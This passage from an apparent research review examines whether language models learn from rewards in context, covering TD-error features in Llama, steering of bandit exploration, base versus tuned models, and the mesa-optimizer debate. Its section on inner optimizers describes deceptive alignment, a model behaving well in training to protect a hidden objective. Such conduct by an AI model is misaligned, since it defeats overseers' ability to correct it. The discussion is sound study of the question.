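| Grid | Predicts the moves of a Q-learning algorithm | At least 0.75 for each of four features | Worse predictions |
| Graph | Predicts the next word in a random walk, without rewards | 0.60 | Accuracy falls from 24.3% to 18.9% |

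In the Two-Step task, the first choice leads to one of two states and earns nothing, and the second earns a fixed number of points. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven episodes. It did significantly better than chance and often found the best sequence. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama did no better than chance.

Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than a version that ignored future rewards, with error scores of 2,729 and 2,864 (lower is better). The difference is statistically significant but small. If the scores cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, random guessing would score about 3,190. Q-learning would then have given Llama's choices an average probability of about 55%, compared with 54% for the other version.

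The best-matching feature, in layer 34, also followed the error when the researchers changed the rewards or the effects of the first choice halfway through a run. A correlation of 0.58 means the error accounts for about a third of the feature's variation. Even this figure may overstate the match, because the researchers picked the best match from many features. They also averaged the error over the last four steps, partly because this fitted the model's internal activity well.

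The interventions are stronger evidence. Setting this one feature to zero before each choice significantly lowered Llama's rewards. Multiplying it by −10 made later features match Q-learning's values and errors less closely. As a control, the researchers switched off the feature in the same layer least correlated with the error, and this did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning's. The control would be more convincing if they had chosen a feature about as active as the first, since removing a nearly inactive feature changes little.

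### Which version of Llama?

Demircan and colleagues do not say whether their "Llama 3 70B" is the base model or the instruction-tuned one. They describe it as trained simply to predict the next token, and their prompts are plain text without chat formatting. Both details suggest the base model. This matters because only a base model can show what text prediction alone produces.

The researchers repeated most of the analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Neither model played the Two-Step task as well as Llama, though the correlations were similar. The researchers did not repeat the interventions, so the evidence that the features affect behavior comes only from Llama.

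### Could something simpler explain the match?

Demircan and colleagues found that Q-learning predicted Llama's choices in the Two-Step task better than a rule of repeating the actions from the best episode so far. A player could do well in the task by following that rule.

The rule was harder to exclude as an explanation in the grid task, where a Q-learning algorithm crosses a 5-by-5 grid and gets −1 for every move except the one that reaches the goal, which earns +1. The start and the goal stayed the same, so repeating the best route predicted the algorithm's moves about as well as Llama did. When the researchers used a 7-by-7 grid with random starting points, the rule predicted moves at about chance level, but Llama still learned to predict them.

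That result could also arise without Q-learning. The prompt gives the player's coordinates, so Llama could work out where the goal is and predict moves toward it. Squares near the goal have higher values in Q-learning, so a feature that tracked distance to the goal would correlate with those values.

Llama used the rewards in the grid task. It predicted the same moves better with true rewards than with random ones. Removing the rewards also hurt its later predictions. Reversing their signs hurt less, which makes sense because the move that reaches the goal still has a different reward from all the others.

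### The dispute over graphs

The graph task has 15 words in three groups, and each word has four neighbors. A random walk moves from neighbor to neighbor, and Llama predicts the next word. The best possible accuracy is 25%, and Llama nearly reached it after about 100 steps.

TD errors can also help an algorithm learn a successor representation, which is a map of the places it is likely to visit later. Demircan and colleagues found that the successor representation matched Llama's features better than a table of which word tends to follow which (0.62 versus 0.49). Its TD error also matched much better than a measure of how surprising each word was (0.60 versus 0.18).

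The evidence from switching off features is weakest in the graph task. To switch off a feature, the researchers replaced Llama's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which is never perfect. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, a post on related experiments, notes that this error affects a model's performance. In the Two-Step and grid tasks, the researchers used the same replacement when they tested control features. But in the graph task, the 24.3% accuracy comes from the unaltered model, so the imperfect reconstruction may have caused some of the drop to 18.9%.

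*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) used a similar task and found that a model's representations of words came to mirror the graph. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model doesn't need this map to predict the next word, because an induction circuit offers a simpler way. An induction circuit is a set of attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier text. If word B followed word A earlier, the circuit predicts B the next time A appears. In a random walk, this always gives a valid neighbor. Switching off these heads substantially reduced the model's accuracy.

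The map-like pattern could also have a simpler cause. If the model mixes each word's representation with those of the words just before it, words from the same group will end up with similar representations. The result would resemble a successor representation even if the model did no TD learning.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B a mix of walks on a grid and walks on a ring, and found that the model represented the two shapes separately. When they copied late-layer activity from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, the model's predictions switched almost completely to the grid. They conclude that the model both infers the overall shape and uses induction circuits.

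Their most specific test can be interpreted another way. The copied activity favored steps that never appeared in the ring prompt, which they take as evidence against simple copying of past steps. But that activity came from a prompt with a long walk on the grid, where an induction circuit could already have found those steps. The representations also matched the ring slightly less closely as the prompt grew, with their measure rising from 0.785 to 0.828 (lower values mean a closer match).

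This dispute weakens the claim that Llama uses TD learning for graphs, but it does not involve rewards and does not explain the results of the Two-Step task.

### Steering a model toward indecision

Rahn and colleagues studied two-button bandit tasks, mostly using the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral-8x7B. Each button's rewards had an average near 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The model wrote a short thought before each choice and soon settled on one button, even when both had the same average. Raising the temperature barely changed this until the model stopped giving valid answers.

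They looked for a pattern of internal activity that goes with being undecided. At each step, they generated 25 answers to the same prompt and calculated the entropy of the choices. Entropy is 0 if all the answers pick the same button, about 0.50 if they split 20 to 5, and at most 0.69, for an even split. They then combined the activity from 65 runs of 50 rounds:

steering vector = average of (activity in this round − average activity in this run), weighted by entropy

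Subtracting each run's average removes what is particular to that run. In new games, the researchers added a multiple of this vector to the activity in a middle layer while the model wrote its answer.

The model's choices became much more varied, and it was less likely to commit early. A vector with the same numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the vector's direction matters, not just its size. A vector from the button game also worked when the prompt described slot machines, and vice versa. The method had a similar effect on DBRX, another instruction-tuned model.

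Rahn and colleagues conclude that the models explicitly represent uncertainty about their decisions. The vector clearly affects the entropy of the model's choices, but that entropy doesn't measure how much the model has learned about each button. The results don't show that Mixtral tracks a separate uncertainty for each button, as UCB does. The researchers also measured how varied the choices were, but not whether steering earned more reward.

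The vector may partly represent how early it is in the game. Entropy fell quickly in every kind of game, so the weighting favors activity from early rounds. Adding the vector might make the model act as if the game had just begun. Comparing early and late rounds with equal entropy would help separate entropy from the stage of the game.

Steering also changed the written thoughts, replacing words such as "superior" and "reinforces" with words such as "variance" and "uncertainty". But thoughts alone are a poor guide to exploration. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found no detectable correlation between a reasoning model's stated intention to explore and how new or rare its actions were. The correlation became positive when the model had a tool that estimated uncertainty.

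### Values that do not decide the action

A model can also contain useful information without acting on it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had models cross a 5-by-5 grid while seeing only the neighboring squares. They fitted a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal activity to estimate how close each move would bring it to the goal.

| Model | Steps where the probe was right and the model wrong | Success before steering | Success after steering |
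|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.3% | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 58% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 34.2% | 59% | 68% |

The model was right and the probe wrong in less than 2% of steps. The probe's advantage over the model looks like an internal version of the knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues found in written reasoning. But the probe learned from the correct answers for 1,200 maps, so it may have combined information that the model itself never turned into a value.

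Pushing the activity in the probe's own direction had little reliable effect on choices. The gains in the table come from pushing it in a different direction, which Luo and colleagues found by measuring how activity changes when move values change. The probe still determined which move to favor, so some of the improvement comes from the probe's training. None of the three models is a base model.

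Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report value and TD-error signals in models that are solving reasoning problems. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, switching off a chosen 1% of the units in one early layer cut accuracy on mathematics from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Switching off random units made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen units may just be ones with unusually large activity. The reward here is the correctness of the model's own answer and does not appear in the prompt. The Qwen model had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the result gives little evidence about what text prediction alone produces.

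### A learning rule or a familiar task?

If a feature tracks the TD error and changing it alters later value estimates and choices, the model probably computes something like that error and uses it. The Two-Step results support this for one task. They do not show that the whole learning rule is Q-learning, because any method that learns which actions lead to reward needs quantities that resemble action values.

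Fang and Rajan (2025) describe a different method in *From Memories to Maps*. They trained a small transformer to find rewards in mazes from a record of past exploration, and it often reached the goal after a single earlier reward. They found that the model stored partial results while reading the record and retrieved them when it had to act, rather than using Q-learning or planning step by step over a map. Demircan and colleagues did not compare Llama with this kind of method.

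The TD features also don't show that Llama has a general rule for learning from rewards. Llama may instead recognize the kind of task and recall how players behave in it. The Two-Step task comes from a well-known psychology experiment, grid worlds are a textbook example of reinforcement learning, and the Two-Step prompt describes Llama as "an optimal reinforcement learning agent". Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, found internal features for recognizing tasks, which represent the task to carry out and can make a model do it without examples.

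Demircan and colleagues also trained separate autoencoders for each task, and the features they switched off were in different layers, so whether the same feature responds to errors in more than one task is unknown. If a feature found in the Two-Step task also controlled learning in an unfamiliar game, that would be much better evidence of a general rule.

Finding values and error signals inside a model does not establish that it has a lasting objective, a question central to arguments about inner optimizers. Llama represented values in the grid task while predicting another player's moves, and it had similar error signals in the graph task, which involved no reward. Such quantities are useful to a model that predicts text about reward-seeking players, even if the model seeks no reward itself.

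## Do completion models and chat models behave differently?

Some early experiments used completion models, a label that covers both base models and instruction-tuned ones. What each experiment shows about text prediction alone depends on which kind it used.

### Which completion models were base models?

The confusion is worst with OpenAI's older models, because some of their names differ only by a prefix. In a notice about models due to retire in January 2024, OpenAI describes ada, babbage, curie and davinci as base GPT-3 models. It lists text-davinci-003 among "older completion models" and directs users of that model to a replacement in the style of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early line of instruction-following models. According to a model list that OpenGenus reposted, code-davinci-002 is a base model and text-davinci-002 is an InstructGPT model built on it. OpenAI's documentation describes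 a later model with a similar name, *davinci-002*, as a replacement for the old base models and notes that base models "are not trained with instruction following".

Researchers often name models imprecisely in their papers. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, used text-davinci-002 and called it GPT-3, although OpenAI had tuned it. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, call their model only "Davinci". That was the base model's name, but OpenAI also offered tuned versions by then, so it is unclear which one they used.

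| Model | Use | Tuned after text prediction? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, OPT | Completion | No | In-context policy iteration, where they failed |
| code-davinci-002 (Codex) | Completion | No | Possibly the model that succeeded at in-context policy iteration |
| "Davinci" | Completion | Unclear | Horizon task |
| text-davinci-001, -002 and -003 | Completion | Yes | General Pattern Machines, two-armed bandits |
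| PaLM 2-L | Completion | One version no, one yes | OPRO |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 chat | Chat | Yes | Button task |

The models that improved in the General Pattern Machines experiments were instruction-tuned, even though the method only requires a model to continue a pattern, which is what a base model does.

### The horizon task

Binz and Schulz gave Davinci a test that psychologists use to tell directed exploration from random exploration. Each game has two slot machines and goes as follows:

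1. The player sees the results of four plays that the experimenter chose. Either each machine has two results, or one has three and the other has one.
2. The player then makes either one free choice or six.
3. The researchers look at the first free choice and compare the short games with the long ones.

New information can't help a player who has only one choice left, but it can help one who has six. A player who explores on purpose should therefore explore more in long games. If the player has seen only one result from a machine, choosing that machine more often in long games is a sign of directed exploration. If the player has seen two results from each machine, neither is more informative, so choosing the one with the lower average more often in long games is a sign of random exploration. For example, if machine J paid 15 and 11 dollars and machine F paid 37 and 28, choosing J counts as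 random exploration.

Davinci's average regret was 2.72, compared with 3.24 for people who played the same game. The two did equally well in short games. In long games, Davinci started with lower regret but improved less, and people had caught up by the last choice.

Unlike people, Davinci did not explore more when it had more choices left. It was no more likely to choose the less familiar machine with six choices remaining than with one, and its choices were no more random. It strongly favored the machine with more results in the prompt, even when there was no reason to. Binz and Schulz think this partly reflects training on text prediction, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again. Schmied and colleagues later suggested the same cause for the frequency bias of small Gemma models.

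Binz and Schulz credit Davinci with rudimentary random exploration because the difference between the machines' average payoffs affected its choices. But that result mainly shows that Davinci preferred the machine that had paid more. They also ran Davinci at temperature zero, so any apparent randomness must come from differences between prompts, such as the order of the payoffs.

### Learning from one casino to the next

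Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether a model gets better at bandit tasks as it plays more of them. Text-davinci-002 played in five casinos in a row, each with two new slot machines and ten rounds, and the prompt kept the results from every earlier casino. The machines' average rewards were spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 8.

Within a casino, regret fell over the first four rounds and then leveled off. In the first casino, the model did worse than both Greedy and UCB. By the time it had played in four casinos, it matched Greedy and was only slightly behind UCB. The improvement from one casino to the next was statistically clear but much smaller than within a casino.

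Part of the gain came from learning what rewards to expect. Before each casino, the researchers asked the model how rewarding it expected a machine to be. At first its answers averaged 545 points and varied widely. By the end they averaged 6.5, the right order of magnitude but still too optimistic, since the true average was 0.

The model also became greedier. It avoided uncertain machines from the start, and this tendency weakened only slightly. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that it improved by exploiting more consistently. Consistent exploitation is a good strategy over ten rounds, so matching Greedy is evidence that the model learned from rewards but not that it learned to explore.

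### What CogBench measured

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on seven psychology experiments, including the horizon task. Of the seven well-known models it reports in detail, all but one earned more than people did on the horizon task. Almost none showed human-like exploration. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which showed more random exploration than people did.

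The researchers then estimated how training, size and prompting affect behavior:

| Factor | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Human-feedback training | Behavior 11.7% closer to people's, and confidence that better matched accuracy |
| More parameters | Better overall performance and more planning |
| More training data, or training on code | No clear effect on performance or planning |
| Chain of thought | Probability estimates 9% more accurate, planning score up 65% |
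| Stating general principles first | Probability estimates 3% more accurate, planning score up 119% |

The planning score comes from a game in which a spaceship reaches the chosen planet 70% of the time and otherwise lands on another. Suppose a ship bound for planet X lands on planet Y and the player finds treasure there. A player who plans will choose the ship to Y next time, whereas one who just repeats rewarded actions will choose the ship to X again.

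The researchers did not estimate how human-feedback training or model size changes the two exploration measures. They tested the prompting methods on five models, and only for probability estimates and planning.

The estimates for human-feedback training also don't compare base models with tuned ones, because the group without such training includes text-davinci-002 and the instruction-tuned versions of two open models, Falcon and MPT. Of the 35 models, 24 are versions of Llama 2. The analysis accounted for which models belong to the same family, but the results still depend heavily on Llama 2.

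The closest thing to a direct comparison is between the base and chat versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They performed about equally well across the tasks, but only the chat version had high random exploration. The exploration result comes from one pair of models on one task. The models again ran at temperature zero, so the measure reflects how closely their choices followed the averages in short and long games, not how much their answers vary under sampling.

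### Tuning makes answers more predictable

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) measured that variation directly by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's instruction-tuned model. The other three came from Tulu, an open set of tuning methods, of which one had learned from example answers, one from comparisons between better and worse answers, and one from both plus reinforcement learning.

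The first test was to give a random whole number from 0 to 10. All the tuned versions strongly favored 7, and Meta's version chose it most of the time. The base model also chose 7 more than any other number, but its answers were spread much more evenly. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the tuned models usually repeated none, while the base model's lists most often had three repeats, as truly random lists of that length do.

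The models also played rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game against a program that read their move probabilities and chose the best reply. Scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 in rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 in the hiding game.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hiding, 8B | Hiding, 70B |
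|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Meta's tuned version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Tulu, example answers | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, comparisons | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, all stages | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

The base model was the hardest to predict in every case, though it was still far from random. In rock-paper-scissors, the tuned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, but the base model did not do so consistently. If tuned models react to bandit rewards in the same way, an early success could make them commit to one option too soon. But West and Potts did not test bandits, and bandit prompts don't instruct the model to choose unpredictably.

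Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems can reduce variety too. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) measured the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model's output on contest mathematics. At a temperature of 0.6, it was about 0.47 for the base model and about 0.22 for a version trained with reinforcement learning. Raising the trained version's temperature to 0.9 made its entropy match the base model's. But temperature doesn't undo every effect of tuning, since West and Potts found that biases in the random numbers persisted when they used temperature to adjust for entropy.

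### Less randomness, same curiosity

A model can lose random exploration and keep its directed exploration. The rule that Zhang and colleagues fitted, with β for consistency and φ for the pull of uncertainty, shows why. Take the earlier example, in which arm A has the higher estimated reward but arm B is more uncertain. If tuning tripled β and changed nothing else, the probability of choosing B would change as follows:

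| Player | β = 0.44 | β = 1.32 |
|---|---|---|
| No directed exploration (φ = 0) | 29% | 7% |
| Directed exploration as in people (φ = 1.08) | 52% | 55% |

The first player tries B only because its choices are partly random, so it nearly stops trying B when they become more consistent. The second player values B slightly more than A because B is uncertain, so greater consistency makes it try B a little more often. More predictable output therefore reduces exploration most in a model that explores only through randomness.

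Tuning could also change φ. Reasoning raised φ in Zhang and colleagues' short two-armed games, and reasoning models have had extra training to reason well. Tuning could therefore increase or decrease exploration overall, and the effect could differ between instruction tuning and reasoning training.

### Predicting people instead of earning rewards

Two large studies from 2026 compare base models with their tuned versions, but they score how well each model predicts people's choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants, including many bandit tasks. They gave each model a transcript and measured the probability it assigned to what the person did next.

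Base models predicted people's choices better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training, but the gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The tuned models' top-ranked choice was also correct less often. Overconfidence alone can't explain this, because greater certainty would not change which choice a model ranks first.

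This seems to contradict CogBench, where human-feedback training made models more like people. But CogBench compared summaries of how each model played, such as its planning score, while Binz and colleagues tested predictions of individual choices. They also compared each tuned model with its own base model, which makes their result better evidence about what tuning does.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models and found that which one predicted people better depended on whether the game was repeated. In repeated games such as bargaining, the base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the tuned model in 22. In one-shot games, the tuned model predicted better in 57 comparisons and the base model in 14. Even within the repeated bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games,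 tuned models predicted better in the first round, before there was any history, and base models predicted better from the second round on.

Good choices in a bandit task also depend on history, so base models might use that history differently from tuned ones. But predicting a person's choices is a different task from earning rewards, because a base model that continues a human transcript well would reproduce people's mistakes as well as their exploration.

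### The missing comparison

Direct tests seem rare. No known study from 2025 or 2026 gave a base model and its tuned version the same bandit and compared their rewards. Zhang and colleagues ran the models in their main experiments through chat interfaces, and *Semantic Bandits* tested tuned models. Chen and colleagues report improvements over a "base model", but they use the phrase for the model before their bandit training, which is not necessarily a model trained only on text. In optimization, the nearest comparison is OPRO, where the base and tuned versions of PaLM 2-L did about equally well with different prompts.

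Running both kinds of model on the button task would not settle the question, partly because the answer format can affect the result. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, base models put about 90% of their probability on valid answers when the prompt ended with a half-finished data field for the decision, but less than 10% when the ending was looser. A base model could therefore fail a bandit test because it doesn't give a usable answer, regardless of what it has learned about the arms. Format did not explain the result in their own study, because base models still won about five times as often when both models received plain text, and also when both received the tuned model's chat format.

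Tuned models are also trained to follow instructions. When *Semantic Bandits* added "Make sure to explore" to the prompt, two tuned models tried nearly every arm in most conditions. If a base model tried fewer arms under the same prompt, the difference might come from how it responds to instructions rather than how it learns from rewards.

Chain of thought also complicates the comparison. CogBench's standard prompts allow only a one-token answer, which suits a completion model but prevents a reasoning model from reasoning before it answers. *TextBandit* (2025) removed chain of thought and found that Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the larger Qwen3-8B. The larger model kept generating reasoning instead of a short answer, so its low score may have little to do with exploration.

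Model size also matters. In preliminary tests for *Semantic Bandits*, two models with 8 billion parameters explored too little to be useful, while Qwen3-14B did about as well as Qwen3-32B. GPT-J and OPT failed at in-context policy iteration, but they were much smaller than the Codex model that succeeded, so their failure is weak evidence about base models in general.

### What a chat model's result can show

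When a chat model succeeds at a task, as GPT-4 did on the button task, we can't conclude that text prediction alone would have produced the behavior, because the developer has also trained the model to follow instructions.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. If a chat model abandons the best arm early, training on text prediction may have made it greedy, or tuning may have removed the variety that kept the base model trying other arms. In the second case, the base model might abandon the best arm less often, though it would not necessarily explore more intelligently.

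Only base models can provide evidence about prediction alone, and there is little of it. The clearest case is base PaLM 2-L in OPRO, though OPRO's program did much of the selecting. The Codex model in in-context policy iteration and Llama 3 70B in the Two-Step task would also count if they were base models.

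## Is this goal-directed optimization?

Even if a base model explored a bandit as well as UCB does, its rewards would not show whether it was optimizing anything. It might compare the arms and aim for the best one, or it might continue the text as if it were a record of a good player. Both could earn the same rewards, so answering the question requires a definition of optimization that does not depend on how much reward the model earns.

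### Mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer and defined it by internal structure. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches for weights that score well. If the trained network also runs a search of this kind, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective of that search is its mesa-objective. The programmers do not choose the mesa-objective, so it can differ from the one they trained for.

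Behavior alone cannot show whether a system meets this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, the goal an observer would infer from what the system does. Regret and suffix failures measure behavior, so they can reveal at most a behavioral objective. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and described this definition as mechanistic.

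Why would training produce a second optimizer? Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model of the tradeoff:

optimization applied to each task = (P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total optimization that training can do, and N is the number of tasks that each need a different strategy. The trained network can add x to each task by doing its own search, but building a network that can do so uses up f(x) of P. Suppose P is 100, and building a network that adds 2 uses up 50. With 10 tasks, each task gets 10 without search and 50/10 + 2 = 7 with it. With 100 tasks, each gets 1 without search and 2.5 with it, so search becomes worthwhile when the tasks are varied enough.

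Some of the other factors that Hubinger and colleagues list apply directly to language models. People often act as optimizers, so a system that predicts people may have to reproduce something like their goal-directed reasoning, which it could then reuse. Memory also favors search because a system that can store intermediate results can compute for longer. A written chain of thought gives a language model this kind of memory. But Hubinger and colleagues expected most models of their time to be collections of well-tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it.

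### Three separate claims

People who say that a prompted model "maximizes reward" may mean any of these:

1. The model can pursue an objective that the prompt states.
2. It does so through an internal search or learning process.
3. It has an objective of its own that outlasts the prompt.

None of these implies the next. A model could pursue a stated objective using learned habits, without search. It could also be an optimizer by the definition above while it searches for whatever the current prompt rewards, but keep no goal afterwards.

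The lasting goal matters most for deceptive alignment, the worst case that Hubinger and colleagues describe. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training so that training will not change its real objective. It has a reason to do this only if its objective concerns what happens after its next weight update, so an objective that disappears with the prompt would not lead to this behavior.

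Good evidence supports the first claim in some tasks, such as the button task when GPT-4 was given the one prompt that worked. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), who developed the ICRL prompting method described earlier, conclude from its results that reinforcement learning emerges in language models while they run. This is a version of the second claim, but their evidence is that the models improved, which does not show why they improved. Kwon and colleagues conclude the opposite because altering the rewards had little effect. They cannot tell whether their models failed to understand the rewards or understood them but still followed their own preferences about which attempt to imitate.

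### Three explanations of rising reward

A model's reward could rise because its weights contain a general process for learning from rewards. It could also rise because the prompt describes a capable agent and the model predicts what that agent would do. Or the model could copy and vary what is in its prompt while the surrounding program keeps the good attempts. These explanations lead to different expectations:

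| | General learning process | Imitation of an agent | Copying and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed exploration | Similar mistakes however the task is worded | Play as good or bad as the agent's would be | Repetition of whatever fills the prompt |
| Misleading names | An effect that fades as rewards come in | A lasting effect if the agent would trust the names | An effect that depends on the text, not the rewards |
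| Altered rewards | Choices follow the false rewards | Choices follow them if the agent's would | Little effect unless the program selects by reward |
| Internal features | Value signals that guide choices in many tasks | Value signals for whichever player the text is about | Copying circuits, with no need for values |

Copying fits the behavior of the smaller models well. Gemma 2B repeated the most frequent action in its history, and Qwen-3.5-9B improved at programming problems even when the rewards were false. Kwon and colleagues also linked the copying to the raw text of past attempts. When they replaced the ten attempts and their rewards with a written note on what had gone wrong, the share of new answers that matched one of those attempts fell from 30.5% to about 12%, lower than with no history.

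But copying and selection cannot easily explain GPT-4's success with the buttons, because the program there summarized the results without removing any.

A general learning process would explain that success, and also why Llama 3 70B got less reward in the Two-Step task when researchers switched off a feature that tracks temporal-difference errors. But such a process should not depend much on the arms' names, and misleading names made Qwen3-32B do much worse. They also sometimes kept Gemini from choosing the best arm, even after the rewards had contradicted its assumptions.

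Imitation easily explains the effect of the option names, because text about an option labeled "Highest Reward" usually treats it as the best one. It also fits the finding that Llama represented values while it predicted another player's moves. But we can imagine a player who would make almost any given series of choices, so the explanation predicts little unless the prompt makes clear which player the model should imitate.

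Imitation and learning can also be the same process. To predict what a good learner will do on an unfamiliar bandit, a model has to work out from the rewards which arm the learner would choose, and that may require doing the same calculations as the learner. A prompt that describes a careless player can help distinguish reward seeking from imitation, because a model would play better than that player if it were seeking reward and just as badly if it were only imitating.

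### Does adapting to rewards show an inner optimizer?

Members of AI safety forums debated this question before most of the experiments on prompted models were done. The debate began with *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post about work from Botvinick's group at DeepMind. The group had used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, on series of related tasks such as bandits. After the researchers froze its weights, the network still learned new tasks from their rewards. The post called this a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization and tentative evidence that training tends strongly toward it. Hubinger and colleagues had already written that this kind of research seemed closer than any other to producing mesa-optimizers.

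The safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the result was "extremely basic RL theory". If the best arm differs from game to game and the player cannot know which it is, no fixed choice does well. With two arms equally likely to be the better one, always picking the left arm is right half the time. Any player who does better must let earlier rewards affect later choices, so successful training on such games has to produce a network that first explores and then exploits. Shah accepted that one could call this a learning algorithm, but objected that forum members had treated a predictable result as important news about inner optimizers.

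Hubinger also disagreed with the post's interpretation. According to another reply, mesa-optimization is defined by how a network produces its behavior, while the experiment showed only what the network did. One participant suggested that a simple rule could produce the same behavior, such as usually choosing the option that had given the most reward over the last ten steps and occasionally choosing at random.

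Defenders of the post replied that, according to researchers in the field, these networks track the quantities an ideal statistical player would use, which takes more than remembering the latest winner. Botvinick's group also found that their network learned faster when the chances of reward changed quickly, even with frozen weights. This evidence makes the simplest rules less likely, but it does not show that the networks search through plans, because UCB and Thompson sampling handle bandits well just by updating a few numbers and picking the highest.

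Participants also disagreed about the definition of an inner optimizer. Some thought that a system could steer toward an outcome without searching through options, as a thermostat does, and could still cause harm if it steered toward the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. If it is not necessary, the case for calling the frozen network an inner optimizer is stronger than under the original definition. Shah's point that nobody should have been surprised by the behavior would still hold.

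A similar argument followed the publication of Algorithm Distillation. A critic on the forums pointed out that the Dark Room tasks differ only in the position of the goal. Once the context contains one successful attempt, the model can infer the goal from where that attempt ended. It therefore needs only a narrow rule, which is to return to where the last rewarded attempt ended, or wander if there is none. This also explains why the transformer trained on experts failed. Every attempt in its training data ended in a reward, so it never had to learn what to do when no reward came. The critic would have changed their mind if a model trained on Dark Room had learned a different kind of task from its context, such as collecting keys and opening boxes.

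Only some of the replies defended the DeepMind result. One pointed to a larger maze in the experiments, where the model had to navigate from images. Another participant would not have been surprised by a complete success, because a model that generates text or actions can already simulate agents, including ones that learn. The narrow-rule objection is also weaker against the Decision-Pretrained Transformer of Lee and colleagues, which matched UCB on new bandits, where one good reward does not reveal which arm is best.

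### Weak exploration need not mean a weak goal

The Greedy algorithm is designed only to maximize reward, yet it often abandons the best arm because its method is poor. Similarly, a language model that stops exploring too early may still be pursuing the stated goal, but badly.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue against judging goals by success alone. They removed the need to explore by giving GPT-OSS-20B a complete map of a grid with walls and a goal. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. Both results are what one would expect from a model that pursues the goal with limited skill.

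Further tests added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. In another version without the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of attempts. It reached the goal in 71% of attempts on these grids, compared with 76% on identical grids without a key.

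Keys usually matter in games of this kind, so the model may have followed a pattern familiar from text even though the prompt gave it a different goal. Misleading names have a similar effect in bandits, but here the model had all the information it needed and did not need to explore.

### Separating ability from its use

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has. They define goal-directedness as follows:

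goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) / (result with full use of ability − result of random choices)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A weak model can do a task badly and still score 1, if its abilities allow no better.

The difficult part is finding out what full use of ability would achieve. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. The average of 16 measurements would reduce that to 0.2 cm. The researchers estimated full use of ability in three steps:

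1. They asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors.
2. They simulated the tower task by adding errors of that size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest.
3. They compared the average height of the simulated towers with that of the towers the model really built.

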